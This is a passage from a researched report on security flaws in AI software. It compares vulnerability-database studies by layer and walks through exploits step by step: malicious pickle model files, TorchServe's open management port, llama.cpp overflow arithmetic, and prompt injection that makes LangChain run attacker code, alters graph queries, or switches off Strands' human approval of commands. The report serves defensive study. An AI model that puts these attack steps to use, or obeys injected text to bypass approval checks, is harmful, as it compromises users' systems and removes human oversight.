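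Code injection was the most common weakness across all 295 advisories, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new class of coding weakness specific to language models.

The CWE labels alone could hardly have revealed a new kind of flaw, because whoever writes an advisory picks from an existing list and would give such a flaw the nearest label or none. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu collected 29 advisories for inference frameworks (programs that run models on an organisation's own machines), and 15 had no CWE number. Some of these involved features peculiar to model servers, such as prefix caching, in which a server reuses its earlier work when two prompts begin the same way. An unusually fast reply can therefore reveal something about an earlier prompt.

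Gomez-Rangel and colleagues argue that the existing categories fit such cases badly, but they too conclude that this software has not introduced entirely new classes of vulnerability. That seems right for the caching example, where the feature that leaks is new but attackers were inferring secrets from response times long before language models.

Shifat and colleagues also randomly sampled 100 of the 260 advisories that affected relevant packages. Two annotators labelled them using OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications, and an advisory could have several labels. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.76 before they resolved their differences. They applied the supply-chain label to 44 advisories, excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs) to 20 and prompt injection to 18.

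The supply-chain label doesn't help much in deciding which layer is at fault, because it covers weaknesses in models, data, tools and dependencies. GitHub's database consists of packages that other software depends on, so a flaw in a model server and a flaw in an agent framework could both qualify. The overlap between labels is more useful, with 37 advisories having more than one. Ten of these combined prompt injection with excessive agency, which together make the confused deputy dangerous.

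### How many flaws need the model

Most of the flaws in these databases can be exploited without prompt injection, although the design argument for blaming the application depends heavily on it. In Wang and colleagues' sample, only 24 flaws, or 4.5 percent, arise because an application trusts the model's output. Eleven of these let an attacker run code, and five let an attacker alter a database query. The rest involve file manipulation, scripts in web pages and, in one case, a forged server request.

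Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, tried to find every flaw of this kind in a larger pool. They looked up all 230 open-source components listed on huntr in three databases. To avoid stray matches, they searched only the fields that name the affected product, not the free-text descriptions. After merging duplicates, they had 2,888 records, which they inspected by hand at about 100 per person per day.

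In the first version of their paper, Ma and colleagues reported 205 flaws that involved a model, about 7 percent of the 2,888 records they started from. They counted a flaw if the model was the attack's entry point, an intermediate step or the target. In the current version, they start from the same records but keep 116, of which only 41 need a model in the attack chain. The drop from 205 to 41 therefore comes from how they selected and labelled the records. Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2 percent) are critical, the highest severity band. With so few flaws, reclassifying two or three would noticeably change that share.

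Shifat's 18 percent for prompt injection is much higher than either figure. Sampling error explains little of the gap, since a random sample of 100 out of 260 has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Differences between the pools could explain more of it. Huntr's list includes general categories such as web servers, Python and C/C++, where few flaws would involve a model, while 92 of Shifat's 100 advisories concern packages built for language models. Shifat's advisories also come from a recent period, when developers were connecting models to many more tools. And an advisory could have prompt injection as one of several labels, whereas Wang and colleagues assigned each flaw a single root cause.

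By any of these counts, most recorded flaws in AI software are LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities. An attacker seeking another customer's data would more often find a missing permission check than a way to get the data by manipulating the model, at least in widely shared open-source code.

This probably understates how common prompt injection is in deployed products, because a mistake in private code like the shop's will rarely get a CVE ID. A missing permission check in a popular package, by contrast, is easy to describe and assign to a product.

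### Smaller samples with other results

Gomez-Rangel and colleagues compared applications with the frameworks that run models for them. They selected 89 popular open-source applications in which a model performs the main function, and three inference frameworks that such applications commonly use. They then collected all 50 advisories posted on these projects' GitHub security pages up to June 2025.

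Of these, 29 concerned the frameworks and 21 the applications. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues call this surprising, because earlier researchers had assumed that most of the risk was in the code that handles users' input. They place 58 percent of the flaws in the model-serving layer, while serving and inference account for about 5 percent of Wang's set. Combining the serving and application layers would hide this disagreement, because the merged layer would contain most of the flaws in both samples.

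The frameworks had more advisories than the applications only because of vLLM, which had 18. Without it, the frameworks would have 11 and the applications 21. A project may have many advisories because its code is poor, because many people examine it, or because its maintainers publish their mistakes, and the count does not show which. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues list advisories for only ten of the 89 applications, but it is hard to believe that the other 79 had no flaws.

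The applications and frameworks differed more convincingly in the kinds of flaw they had than in the number. The applications had the usual website flaws, including six cases of server-side request forgery, five of stored cross-site scripting and several failures to check who was making a request. The frameworks had ten denial-of-service flaws and seven that allowed remote code execution. Every memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a buffer, was in a framework. Some frameworks use C and C++, which leave memory management to the programmer, so this pattern has a clear technical cause and would probably reappear in a larger sample.

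*An Analysis of Real-World Vulnerabilities and Root Causes in the LLM Supply Chain* (Moia, Meneses and Sanz, 2025) counted 719 CVEs disclosed between 2019 and 2024 for 93 libraries related to language models. Just over 37 percent of the libraries, or about 35, had any CVEs, with an average of roughly 20 each. Of the 719 CVEs, 62 percent were high or critical severity. The study covers reusable libraries, not finished applications, and its period begins more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

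In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced the packages imported by the published code of 52 open language models. They found 482 packages, including parts of Python's standard library, and 890 known flaws in them. The most common type was denial of service. Many of these packages are general-purpose, and 60.1 percent appear in only one of the 52 repositories. A flaw in one of them may never matter to an AI product that doesn't call the faulty function or doesn't let strangers supply that function's input.

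### Counting the hardware

In the largest count of AI-related CVEs, the majority are outside both the application and the model server. For *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by the security firm TrendAI, Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues filtered a database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword and then used a language model to check the matches. They identified 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025. Of these, 3,127 (51.4 percent) are in graphics processors (GPUs) and other AI hardware, a category that includes drivers and supporting software. Another 1,624 are in machine-learning frameworks, and 1,243 are in LLM tools and applications.

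A CVE can belong to several of the eight categories, so the category totals add up to 8,204, which is 2,118 more than the number of distinct CVEs. The sum of the categories that look like application software therefore can't be treated as that layer's share. The report also gives no measure of how often its automatic labels agree with a human reader's.

Including hardware flaws would be enough to end the application layer's majority in Wang's sample. The recount places 418 of the 529 flaws, or 79 percent, in that layer. Adding 308 hardware flaws would enlarge the set to 837 and bring the share just below half, and Girnus and colleagues count ten times that many hardware flaws. Under Wang's own classification, with its corrected application-layer total of 265, a single added flaw would end the majority. These calculations combine samples from different periods, so they do not estimate the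 true share.

Removing every CVE with a hardware label from TrendAI's set leaves 2,959, all of them in AI software of some kind. It is uncertain whether most of those belong to the application. LLM tools, agents and Model Context Protocol servers together have 1,708 labels, which is 58 percent of the remaining CVEs if none of the categories overlap. Any overlap would lower that figure, possibly to well below half.

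The hardware majority comes mainly from earlier years. TrendAI's report does not give yearly counts of hardware flaws, but its growth rates and 2026 forecast imply about 748 in 2024 and 909 in 2025. By these estimates, hardware's share was roughly 62 percent for 2018 to 2023, 47 percent for 2024 and 43 percent for 2025. LLM tools have been catching up quickly but still had fewer flaws than hardware in 2025, with 756, or 35 percent.

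Hardware flaws are no longer the majority when only severe flaws are counted. Girnus and colleagues rate 18 percent of the hardware flaws as high or critical, against 45.1 percent of those in LLM tools, which works out at around 560 severe flaws in each category. The comparison is rough because 2,829 of the 6,086 CVEs have no severity score and are counted as not severe in these percentages. Across all categories, 26.2 percent of CVEs are high or critical, or 48.9 percent if the unscored ones are excluded.

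The report's ranking of weaknesses has a similar problem. It uses only the 664 CVEs that have a recorded weakness type, about 11 percent of the total, and these evidently do not represent the rest. Cross-site scripting ranks first, with 62 cases, although more than half the dataset concerns hardware, where Girnus and colleagues say memory corruption is the main problem.

There is a fair case for including hardware, because AI systems depend on graphics processors. A flaw in a graphics driver can let an attacker escape a container and reach other customers' work on the same machine. This would matter to the shop if it ran its own model server or shared one.

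But many of these flaws only help someone who already has access to a machine gain more access, so a stranger who can only submit a support ticket would first need to exploit another flaw. Nvidia's drivers also run on gaming computers, so a flaw in them does not necessarily threaten any AI system. A shop that uses a remote model through a provider's interface would rely on the provider to patch those drivers.

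It is also unclear how much infrastructure to include. AI systems run on operating systems, web servers and routers as much as on graphics processors. TrendAI's database contains 48,164 CVEs for 2025, of which only 2,130 are AI-related by its definition. Counting every flaw that could affect a machine running an AI application would add a large part of the other 46,034, and infrastructure flaws would then far outnumber application flaws. Counting only projects with "LLM" in their description guarantees the opposite result. Neither count is wrong, but the choice of software largely determines each result, and neither shows which of the shop's own systems is most likely to fail.

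### Where people look for flaws

Vulnerability databases contain flaws that people have looked for, and people are often paid to look in particular places. Of the 529 flaws that Wang and colleagues studied, 348 (about two-thirds) came from the bug bounty platform huntr. Ma and colleagues took their list of components from the same platform, so their study is not an independent check on which software has the most flaws.

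Bounties may have a large effect on the number of reported flaws. In Wang's set, user-interface projects with at least one flaw average 10 each, while the ten applications for which Gomez-Rangel and colleagues found advisories average about two. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues took reports only from the projects' own security pages. The two studies also cover different projects and periods, so bounties may not explain the whole gap.

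The mix of reports differs at another bounty programme, TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, where 15 of 35 AI-related submissions concerned Nvidia. In 2025 the programme's Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin added a category for AI infrastructure, with Nvidia's Triton model server among the targets. Girnus and colleagues expect this to bring more reports about model servers, because earlier additions to the contest usually led to a surge. If that happens, the serving layer's share of reports will rise even though the software has not become less secure.

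AI-related CVEs rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021. Girnus and colleagues call the spike artificial and attribute it to Google's audit of TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. Assuming Google fixed the vulnerabilities it found, the audit made TensorFlow safer even though it made the library look worse in the statistics.

AI tools now do part of the searching for vulnerabilities. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*, examined more than 300,000 CVE records covering a decade and found that disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. They also found several times more reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least ten years in widely used code. The counts for AI software miss nearly all of this increase because TrendAI's stops in 2025 and Shifat's in January 2026.

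The new reports may not be spread evenly across the layers. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), most documented discoveries by AI systems are memory-safety flaws, and AI developers concentrate their searches on them. In the sample of Gomez-Rangel and colleagues, these flaws occurred only in inference frameworks, and in TrendAI's report they are mainly in hardware drivers and libraries. A count for 2026 could therefore shift towards serving and infrastructure even if application code is as weak as before, with missing permission checks in web interfaces still undiscovered.

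### What the records leave out

A CVE record does not show whether anyone has exploited the flaw, how many people use the product or how much harm an attack would do them. In a CVE total, a flaw in an abandoned tool counts the same as one in a server with a million users. Girnus and colleagues count CVEs, not attacks. They take the growth in LLM flaws as a sign that attackers are following AI into production, but it could equally mean that researchers and vendors are.

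The studies that started from open-source projects cover little closed software. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may keep flaws confidential. When a provider fixes a flaw in its own hosted assistant, customers have nothing to install, and the public may never hear of it. These studies therefore describe the components developers use to build AI applications better than they describe the applications most people use.

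Even in open projects, much of the relevant discussion happens outside the databases. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face. Fewer than 0.1 percent, or about 300 at most, had a CVE ID. A discussion can be a question, a duplicate or a false alarm, so the rest were not necessarily missed vulnerabilities. But if only one in a hundred described a distinct flaw, that would still be about 3,000 flaws, several times the number in Wang's set.

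The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has not filled the gap. It had 40 public vulnerability entries, all from 2022 and 2023, when *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reviewed it. It focuses on problems that arise during model development and does not cover deployment, where the shop's worst mistakes would occur.

Half of the known flaws in the packages that Liu and colleagues examined had existed for more than 56 months before anyone disclosed them. Much of today's software for language models is newer than that. If its flaws are disclosed at a similar pace, the databases so far mainly contain those that were easy to find or that someone had a reason to look for.

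## Demonstrated exploits in model servers and AI frameworks

Vulnerability records rarely explain how an attack works from start to finish, but researchers have published working exploits for some flaws in model servers. A working exploit proves that the flaw is real and shows what an attacker needs and gains. It is not evidence of how often attackers use the flaw, and researchers usually run the exploit on a machine they set up themselves.

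None of these attacks depends on manipulating the model, and several succeed before it produces a token. They matter most to organisations that run their own model servers, so suppose the shop now runs a downloaded model on its own machines instead of paying a provider.

### Model files that run code

A model file consists mostly of numbers, the model's weights. Developers have long saved such files with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. Pickle allows unsafe deserialization because, as CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains, Python executes the file's instructions for rebuilding the object. These can include a call to a function that runs system commands. An attack takes four steps:

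1. The attacker adds such a call to a model file and publishes the file on a site like Hugging Face.
2. Someone at the shop downloads the model.
3. The loading function follows the instructions in the file, including the attacker's.
4. The attacker's command runs with the permissions of the program that loaded the file. On a model server, that may give access to customers' prompts and to the keys for other systems.

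The attacker never has to connect to the shop's network, because the shop fetches the file itself. Blocking incoming connections therefore doesn't help.

PyTorch, the library that most open models use, has a restricted loading mode called `weights_only`, which is meant to accept only harmless objects. PyTorch's documentation treated this mode as safe, but Ji'an Zhou found that a model file could run commands even in this mode, according to the advisory text in Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-32434*. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, according to *CVE-2025-32434* in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software.

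The restricted mode failed again, for a different reason. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) reports that its loader did not properly check a file's instructions or declared sizes. A malicious file could make PyTorch apply a dictionary operation to something that was not a dictionary, which corrupts memory and may let the attacker run code.

Restricted loading also protects only the programs that use it. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, but programs running older versions have to request it. Hugging Face's Transformers library did not request it in one function, which restores the random-number generator's state when someone resumes training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839* warns that a malicious checkpoint could exploit this to run code, mainly on systems with PyTorch below 2.6. The developers had added another safeguard, but Checkmarx's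 *Deserialization of Untrusted Data* notes that it has no effect in those versions. Transformers 5.0.0rc3 fixes the flaw.

Some model repositories also contain ordinary Python code, because a new model design may need code that the server lacks. vLLM has a setting, `trust_remote_code`, that is supposed to block this code unless the operator allows it. The setting has failed in more than one way:

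- vLLM looked up code modules named in a model's configuration and executed them even with the setting off, as Corgea's *vLLM affected by RCE via auto_map dynamic module loading during model initialization* explains.
- Version 0.14.1 still had the setting permanently switched on in the code for two model families. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls this an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records a related mistake, which vLLM's developers fixed in version 0.22.0. They had written a security check as an `assert` statement, which programmers normally use to catch their own errors. Python skips these statements in its optimised mode, so the check did not run for operators who used that mode for speed.

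Incomplete repairs also occur outside vLLM. Wang and colleagues studied 529 flaws, 300 of which had a fix available. About 8 percent of those fixes did not work, and 34 flaws recurred as a result.

Hugging Face's safetensors format removes the pickle problem because it stores only arrays of numbers and their descriptions, with no executable instructions. It would not have prevented the vLLM failures, where the malicious code sits in a separate file next to the weights.

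### Management interfaces without a login

TorchServe, a server for PyTorch models, had a management interface that unauthorized users could access. Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, reported this and several related flaws to Amazon and Meta in July 2023. It named the flaws ShellTorch.

TorchServe accepts requests for predictions on one port and management commands on another. According to Oligo Security's *ShellTorch Explained*, the documentation stated that only programs on the same machine could reach the management port. The default configuration in fact opened it on every network interface, with no login, while the startup script still printed the local address. An attacker who could reach the port could take over the server as follows:

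1. The attacker asks TorchServe to register a new workflow, which is a package of models and processing steps, and supplies a web address for it.
2. TorchServe checks the address against a list of allowed sites. The default list allows every site, so the server downloads the attacker's package. This is the server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2023-43654.
3. TorchServe saves the package in its model folder. The package includes a Python file that tells the server how to handle requests.
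4. TorchServe loads that file, and the attacker's code runs.

Each step of this attack uses a feature that works as designed, but the attacker should not have had access to it. The attack requires no memory corruption or stolen password, and it does not involve the model. The documentation made the danger easier to miss by listing the allowed-sites setting under performance tuning.

TorchServe also had a path-traversal flaw, CVE-2023-48299, in how it unpacked the package, a compressed archive. It did not check that the archive's file names led to places inside the model folder, so an attacker could put a file anywhere TorchServe had permission to write. The attacker could replace a Python file elsewhere on the machine and wait for a program to load it. Attackers could get in through the management port, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-48299* (2023) warns that they could also hide harmful files in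 public models for others to download. The fix checks every path before extracting anything.

The fix for the download flaw was much weaker. Version 0.8.2 added a warning for operators who kept the default list, as GCVE's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023) records, but the server would still fetch a package from any address. Meta did more by closing the management port by default, a change Oligo Security dates to October 2, 2023. TorchServe later began to require an access token, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe*. PyTorch's *Model API Control* adds that users can no longer register or delete models on a running server unless the operator enables this. PyTorch has since stopped maintaining TorchServe, so newly discovered flaws may go unfixed.

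Some evidence suggests that people still try this attack. GCVE's entry includes data from the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers to attract attackers. The decoys first recorded attempts to use CVE-2023-43654 in November 2025 and received 48 connections on October 20, 2026, more than three years after Oligo reported the flaw. Connections to a decoy do not show that a real server was compromised, and the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities does not list the flaw.

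Ray's dashboard, which had no login by design, now has a similar remedy. According to Anyscale, the company behind Ray, the operator sets a token when starting a cluster, and Ray's components check it on every request. All components share this token, so an attacker who steals it from one of them could use it across the cluster.

A firewall works against this kind of attack, but not against a malicious support ticket. Customers never need the management port, so the shop can block it without inspecting any requests. Blocking it prevents most of the harm, even though the flaw is in the serving layer.

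### Memory errors in parsers

llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, accounts for nine of the 50 advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues collected. Much of it is in C++, so a mistake in reading a model file can cause a buffer overflow.

A model file for llama.cpp states the size of each block of numbers in it. For CVE-2025-53630, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues list two linked weaknesses, an integer overflow and a buffer overflow. A simplified example shows how one leads to the other. A 32-bit counter can hold values up to 4,294,967,295 and then starts again from zero. Suppose a malicious file declares one block of 4,294,967,000 bytes and another of 396:

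- 4,294,967,000 + 396 = 4,294,967,396
- 4,294,967,396 − 4,294,967,296 = 100

The program reserves 100 bytes, although even the smaller block needs 396. When it copies the blocks into place, it writes far past the reserved memory. The real counter in llama.cpp is larger, but the arithmetic works the same way. The fix rejects the file if an addition would overflow.

In CVE-2025-49847, the program treats an unsigned length as a signed number when it reads the vocabulary stored in a model file. An oversized length of 3,000,000,000, for example, becomes −1,294,967,296 when the same 32 bits are read as signed, so it passes a check that the length is below some limit.

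To exploit either flaw, an attacker has to get someone to load a malicious file, as with pickle. The attacker is less certain to gain control of the machine, however, because a memory error often just crashes the program, and exploiting it further takes more work.

These errors may also go unfixed for a long time. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues estimate that a median of 398.5 days passed between the release of a flawed version and its fix in inference frameworks, compared with 41 days in applications. The framework estimate is probably too high, because when an advisory did not state which version introduced a flaw, they assumed it had been there since the project's first release. This assumption affected 14 of the 29 framework flaws but only five of the 17 application flaws.

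A 2026 flaw in vLLM shows that attackers can also reach a memory error through an ordinary request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack chain that affects servers running a video model. The attacker first triggers an error message that contains a memory address. Operating systems place parts of a program at random memory locations so that attackers cannot predict them, and the leaked address undoes much of that protection. The attacker then sends a link to a malicious video. While decoding it, the server writes past the end of a buffer, which the attacker can use to run commands.

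vLLM requires no login by default. Setting an access key did not prevent the attack, because one route processed the request before checking the key. Version 0.14.1 fixes the chain. The overflow itself was in a decoder for the JPEG 2000 image format that vLLM gets from other developers, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778*, which also lists three Red Hat AI products as affected.

If the shop lets customers submit a link to a video of a faulty kettle, and the assistant passes the link to vLLM, a customer could reach this flaw even if a firewall blocked all direct access to the server. The customer would also need to see the error message containing the address, so replacing that message with a generic one would make the attack considerably harder. Having the application download and re-encode the video first would only move the risk to whichever program decoded it.

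### How copied code spread one flaw

Large models often run across several processors or machines, so the parts of the server have to exchange data. Many servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpacks it with pickle. Anyone who can send a message to a connection that uses this function can run code on the server without supplying a model file.

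Oligo first found this mistake in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for building applications on its Llama models. It then looked at other servers and found nearly the same code in several of them, a pattern it named ShadowMQ. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* gives these responses from the projects:

| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that contains only data (October 2024) |
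| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default (May 2025) |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key (May 2025) |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format (June 2025) |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | Left the flaw in place |

Replacing pickle stops an attacker from sending instructions. NVIDIA's check blocks senders who don't have the key, but an attacker who obtains the key or takes over a machine that holds it can still exploit pickle.

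The evidence for copying is strongest for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Oligo also traces Modular's code to vLLM and SGLang. It gives no comparable evidence for TensorRT-LLM, whose developers could have made the same mistake independently, since the unsafe function is the easy one to use. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) presents Meta's flaw as the root cause of the others. Oligo found that flaw first, but this doesn't show that the code originated there. The same article lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, which fall in different severity bands.

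In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws in which SGLang unpacked ZeroMQ messages with pickle without checking who had sent them. One affects servers that generate images or video, and the other affects servers that split part of their work across machines. An attack works only if the relevant feature is on and the attacker knows the port and can send messages to it. Orca Security, which found the flaws, reported that SGLang's maintainers had not responded and that no patch existed. CERT/CC later updated its notice to say that version 0.5.10 addresses the flaws.

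Copying also complicates the counts in vulnerability databases. One mistake received separate CVE numbers for Meta, vLLM, NVIDIA and Modular. Oligo describes the flaws in Sarathi-Serve and SGLang as known but without a CVE at the time. The same error could therefore appear in a database once, four times or six times, depending on who reports it.

### Measuring variants

Developers can repeat each other's mistakes without copying code, just by building the same feature. Dong and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens. They collected 251 published flaws and grouped the 232 that had enough detail by feature and type of mistake. The largest group that spanned several projects contained 16 flaws in four projects that let requests exhaust a server's resources. The next largest contained 13 access-control flaws, also in four projects.

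InfraScope is a set of AI agents that starts from one known flaw and looks for similar ones in other projects. One agent describes how the known flaw works, including where the attacker's data enters, which operation it reaches and which check is missing. It also divides the new project into functional parts. A second agent searches the parts that resemble the one containing the known flaw, then the code connected to them. A third tests each suspected flaw, where possible by running an exploit in an isolated container.

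Dong and colleagues gave InfraScope eight known flaws and 20 projects to search. They compared it with Anthropic's Claude Code and with Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter the results of a conventional code scanner. They then judged all the reports by hand:

| Tool | Suspected flaws reported | Judged real | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfraScope | 31 | 24 | 7 |
| Claude Code | 64 | 25 | 39 |
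| Vulnhalla | 26 | 10 | 16 |

InfraScope produced far fewer false alarms than Claude Code and used about a seventh as many tokens. But it missed 45 of the 69 flaws that the three tools found between them and the researchers judged real. Most of the missed flaws were in code that InfraScope never inspected, because Dong and colleagues limited it to three rounds per project. It missed the most flaws in GPT-SoVITS, a speech program, where it reported the relevant flaws after eight rounds, at about three times the cost. All three tools may also have missed other flaws.

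The LLaMA-Factory flaw, in which a user-supplied path leads to a malicious adapter, led InfraScope to 12 flaws in three other projects, more than any other starting point. In one of these projects, ms-swift, the web interface inserts the user's path into a system command, which starts another program that loads the file. A search for copied code would probably have missed the connection because ms-swift does not call the unsafe loading function directly.

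Most of InfraScope's false alarms concerned features that run code by design, such as a notebook where authorised users run their own programs. Whether such a feature is a flaw depends on who can reach it, which often can't be determined from the code alone. By the time of publication, maintainers had acknowledged 11 of the more than 20 new flaws found in the benchmark and a separate case study, and four had CVE numbers.

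The study gives good reason to check similar projects whenever someone publishes a flaw, but it does not show how often flaws recur. All 251 published flaws come from 18 projects, and Dong and colleagues chose the 20 test projects partly because they had similar counterparts. A random sample of AI software might well contain fewer variants.

### An escape from a shared machine

Some of the most far-reaching AI-related flaws are in the infrastructure layer. In July 2025, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed one, CVE-2025-23266, in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets programs in containers use graphics processors.

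When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host machine, outside the container and with full privileges. In the flawed versions, this helper accepted settings from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. One of those settings makes a program load extra code first. An attacker could put malicious code in the image and use this setting to make the helper load it, which would give the attacker control of the host. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and operators who could not update immediately could disable the helper.

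The attacker must be able to run a container image on the machine, which would be a serious obstacle at the shop. But a cloud provider that rents out graphics processors lets any paying customer do this. If eight customers share a machine and only containers separate them, one malicious customer could reach the models and data of the other seven, even if their applications had no flaws.

The escape is only one entry in a vulnerability database, despite its reach. Giving each customer a separate virtual machine would limit the damage much better, because an attacker who controls the host inside one virtual machine does not automatically gain access to the others. The shop could ask its provider about this before renting, but it could not make the change itself.

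## Demonstrated exploits that pass through the model

An attacker can also reach ordinary software by controlling what a model writes. The application passes the model's output to something that acts on it, such as a database or a web page, and the attack takes effect there. Ma and colleagues found 41 published flaws that need a model in the attack chain, and they sort them by what the software does with the output:

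| What the software does with the output | Flaws | Typical sink |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it as code or as an expression | 20 | A code interpreter |
| Runs it as a query | 7 | A database |
| Lets it choose a tool or the tool's arguments | 7 | Files, commands, outside services |
| Displays it unsafely | 4 | A web page |
| Parses or dispatches it | 3 | The code that turns text into tool calls |

Developers in these cases generally trusted the model's output as if their own program had produced it. But anyone whose text is in the prompt may have influenced that output, so it crosses a trust boundary when it leaves the model.

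### Code and expressions

LLMMathChain is a LangChain component that answers mathematical questions written in plain English. In early versions, the model wrote Python code for the calculation and LangChain ran it. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* traces an attack from source to sink:

1. The attacker types a message where the application expects a maths question.
2. LangChain inserts the message into a prompt template that asks for Python code.
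3. The message tells the model to repeat a piece of code exactly, and the model does so.
4. LangChain sends the output to a Python interpreter, which runs it.

The developers in effect treated the prompt template as the trust boundary, assuming it would keep the model to mathematics. They needed a boundary between the model and the interpreter, where nothing checked the code. NVIDIA found the same flaw in two other LangChain components, one that wrote database queries and one that made web requests.

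LangChain blocked this exploit in version 0.0.141, but by July 2023 a researcher had found another way to exploit the component, which was by then using numexpr, a library for numerical expressions. Wiz's *CVE-2023-39631* explains that numexpr passed expressions to Python's `eval` function, which runs them as code. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023) lists LangChain 0.0.308 as the patched version.

### Database queries

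LangChain's GraphCypherQAChain lets people question a graph database, which stores records as linked nodes. The model translates a question into Cypher, a graph query language, and the component runs the query. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-8309* (2024), an attacker who steers the model can read, change or delete records, including those of other organisations that share the database. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting langchain-community package* (2024) lists versions from 0.2.5 up to, but not including, 0.2.19 as affected.

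There is no boundary here between the model and the database account, and people disagree about who should have added one. LangChain leaves much of that work to whoever deploys its *GraphCypherQAChain*. They must explicitly accept that the component can make dangerous requests, and the documentation advises them to give it a database account with narrow permissions. Red Hat rates the flaw, *CVE-2024-8309*, as low impact, partly because the documentation already required access control.

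A very similar flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents, scored 9.8 out of 10. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55615* (2026) reports that Langroid had already fixed the mistake in its agent for SQL databases but didn't fix it in its Cypher agent until version 0.65.5. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2576*, an attacker could always read and destroy the graph data, and could also reach files on the server if the database account had certain extra privileges.

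Severity scores for these flaws therefore depend partly on whom the scorer holds responsible. Ma and colleagues also give inconsistent figures in their comparison of severity. In their abstract, the share of critical flaws is 15.5 percentage points higher when the model is involved than in other AI-related flaws, but in the body of the paper the gap is 28.8 points.

One of their cases shows that a check works best once the database has parsed the query. LlamaIndex, another framework for AI applications, ran model-written SQL in SQLite, and an attacker could use a command for attaching a second database to create files on the machine. An AI repair agent tried to fix this by searching the query for dangerous keywords, but that also blocked harmless queries, such as one containing a column name like "attach". The developers instead used SQLite's built-in authoriser, which refuses the action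 itself however the query is worded. It runs after SQLite has parsed the query, when there is no longer any doubt about what the query would do.

### Tools and their arguments

The program mcp-markdownify-server converts PDFs, web pages and other material into Markdown, a simple text format, and offers this service to agents through the Model Context Protocol. One of its tools returned the Markdown file at a path the agent supplied, but before version 1.0.0 it would return any file on the machine, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-5273* (2025).

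An attacker could put an instruction in content that the agent would read. The agent would then call the tool with the path to a file, such as one containing passwords, and the tool would return the contents because it did not check whether the path was inside a permitted folder. That check is the usual remedy for path traversal. According to Snyk's *Files or Directories Accessible to External Parties Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package* (2025), the developers had written a fix but not yet released it when Snyk reported the flaw in May 2025.

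Amazon's Strands Agents Tools required a person to approve each system command, but one of the tool's arguments could turn off this step, and the model filled in the arguments. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* describes how a crafted prompt could make the model skip the approval and run commands on the agent's machine. Amazon fixed this in version 0.8.0. The approval setting should have been in the developer's configuration, where the model couldn't change it.

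Tool flaws differ from code and query flaws because the model's output can be well formed. A file path or a true-or-false setting contains no stray syntax to remove, so the application has to check whether the user is allowed to make the request.

### Display and parsing

ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, displayed model output as HTML with the usual sanitisation switched off. A script that an attacker got into the output could run in the browser of anyone who opened the conversation. An AI repair agent added escaping to the code that prepared messages, but messages already wrapped in HTML skipped that code. The developers restored sanitisation at the last step before display, which every message must pass through.

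Attackers can also exploit a less visible step, in which a parser extracts a tool's name and arguments from the model's text output. Ma and colleagues place CVE-2025-9141, a flaw in vLLM's tool-call parser, in this category. If such a parser evaluates arguments as code instead of only reading them, the output can run commands on the model server before the application receives anything. The flaw is therefore in the model-serving layer, although the attacker reaches it through the model.

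A more recent flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's online programming tool, seems to belong here too. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* reports that content could run commands in a user's hosted workspace simply because the agent repeated it to the user. The record mentions markup handling and limits the problem to agents running certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Perhaps those models write tool calls in markup, and Kiro ran quoted calls as if they were real. Amazon has fixed the flaw, but whatever its cause, a team could introduce a similar one by switching models, without editing its own code.

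### EchoLeak, from email to exit

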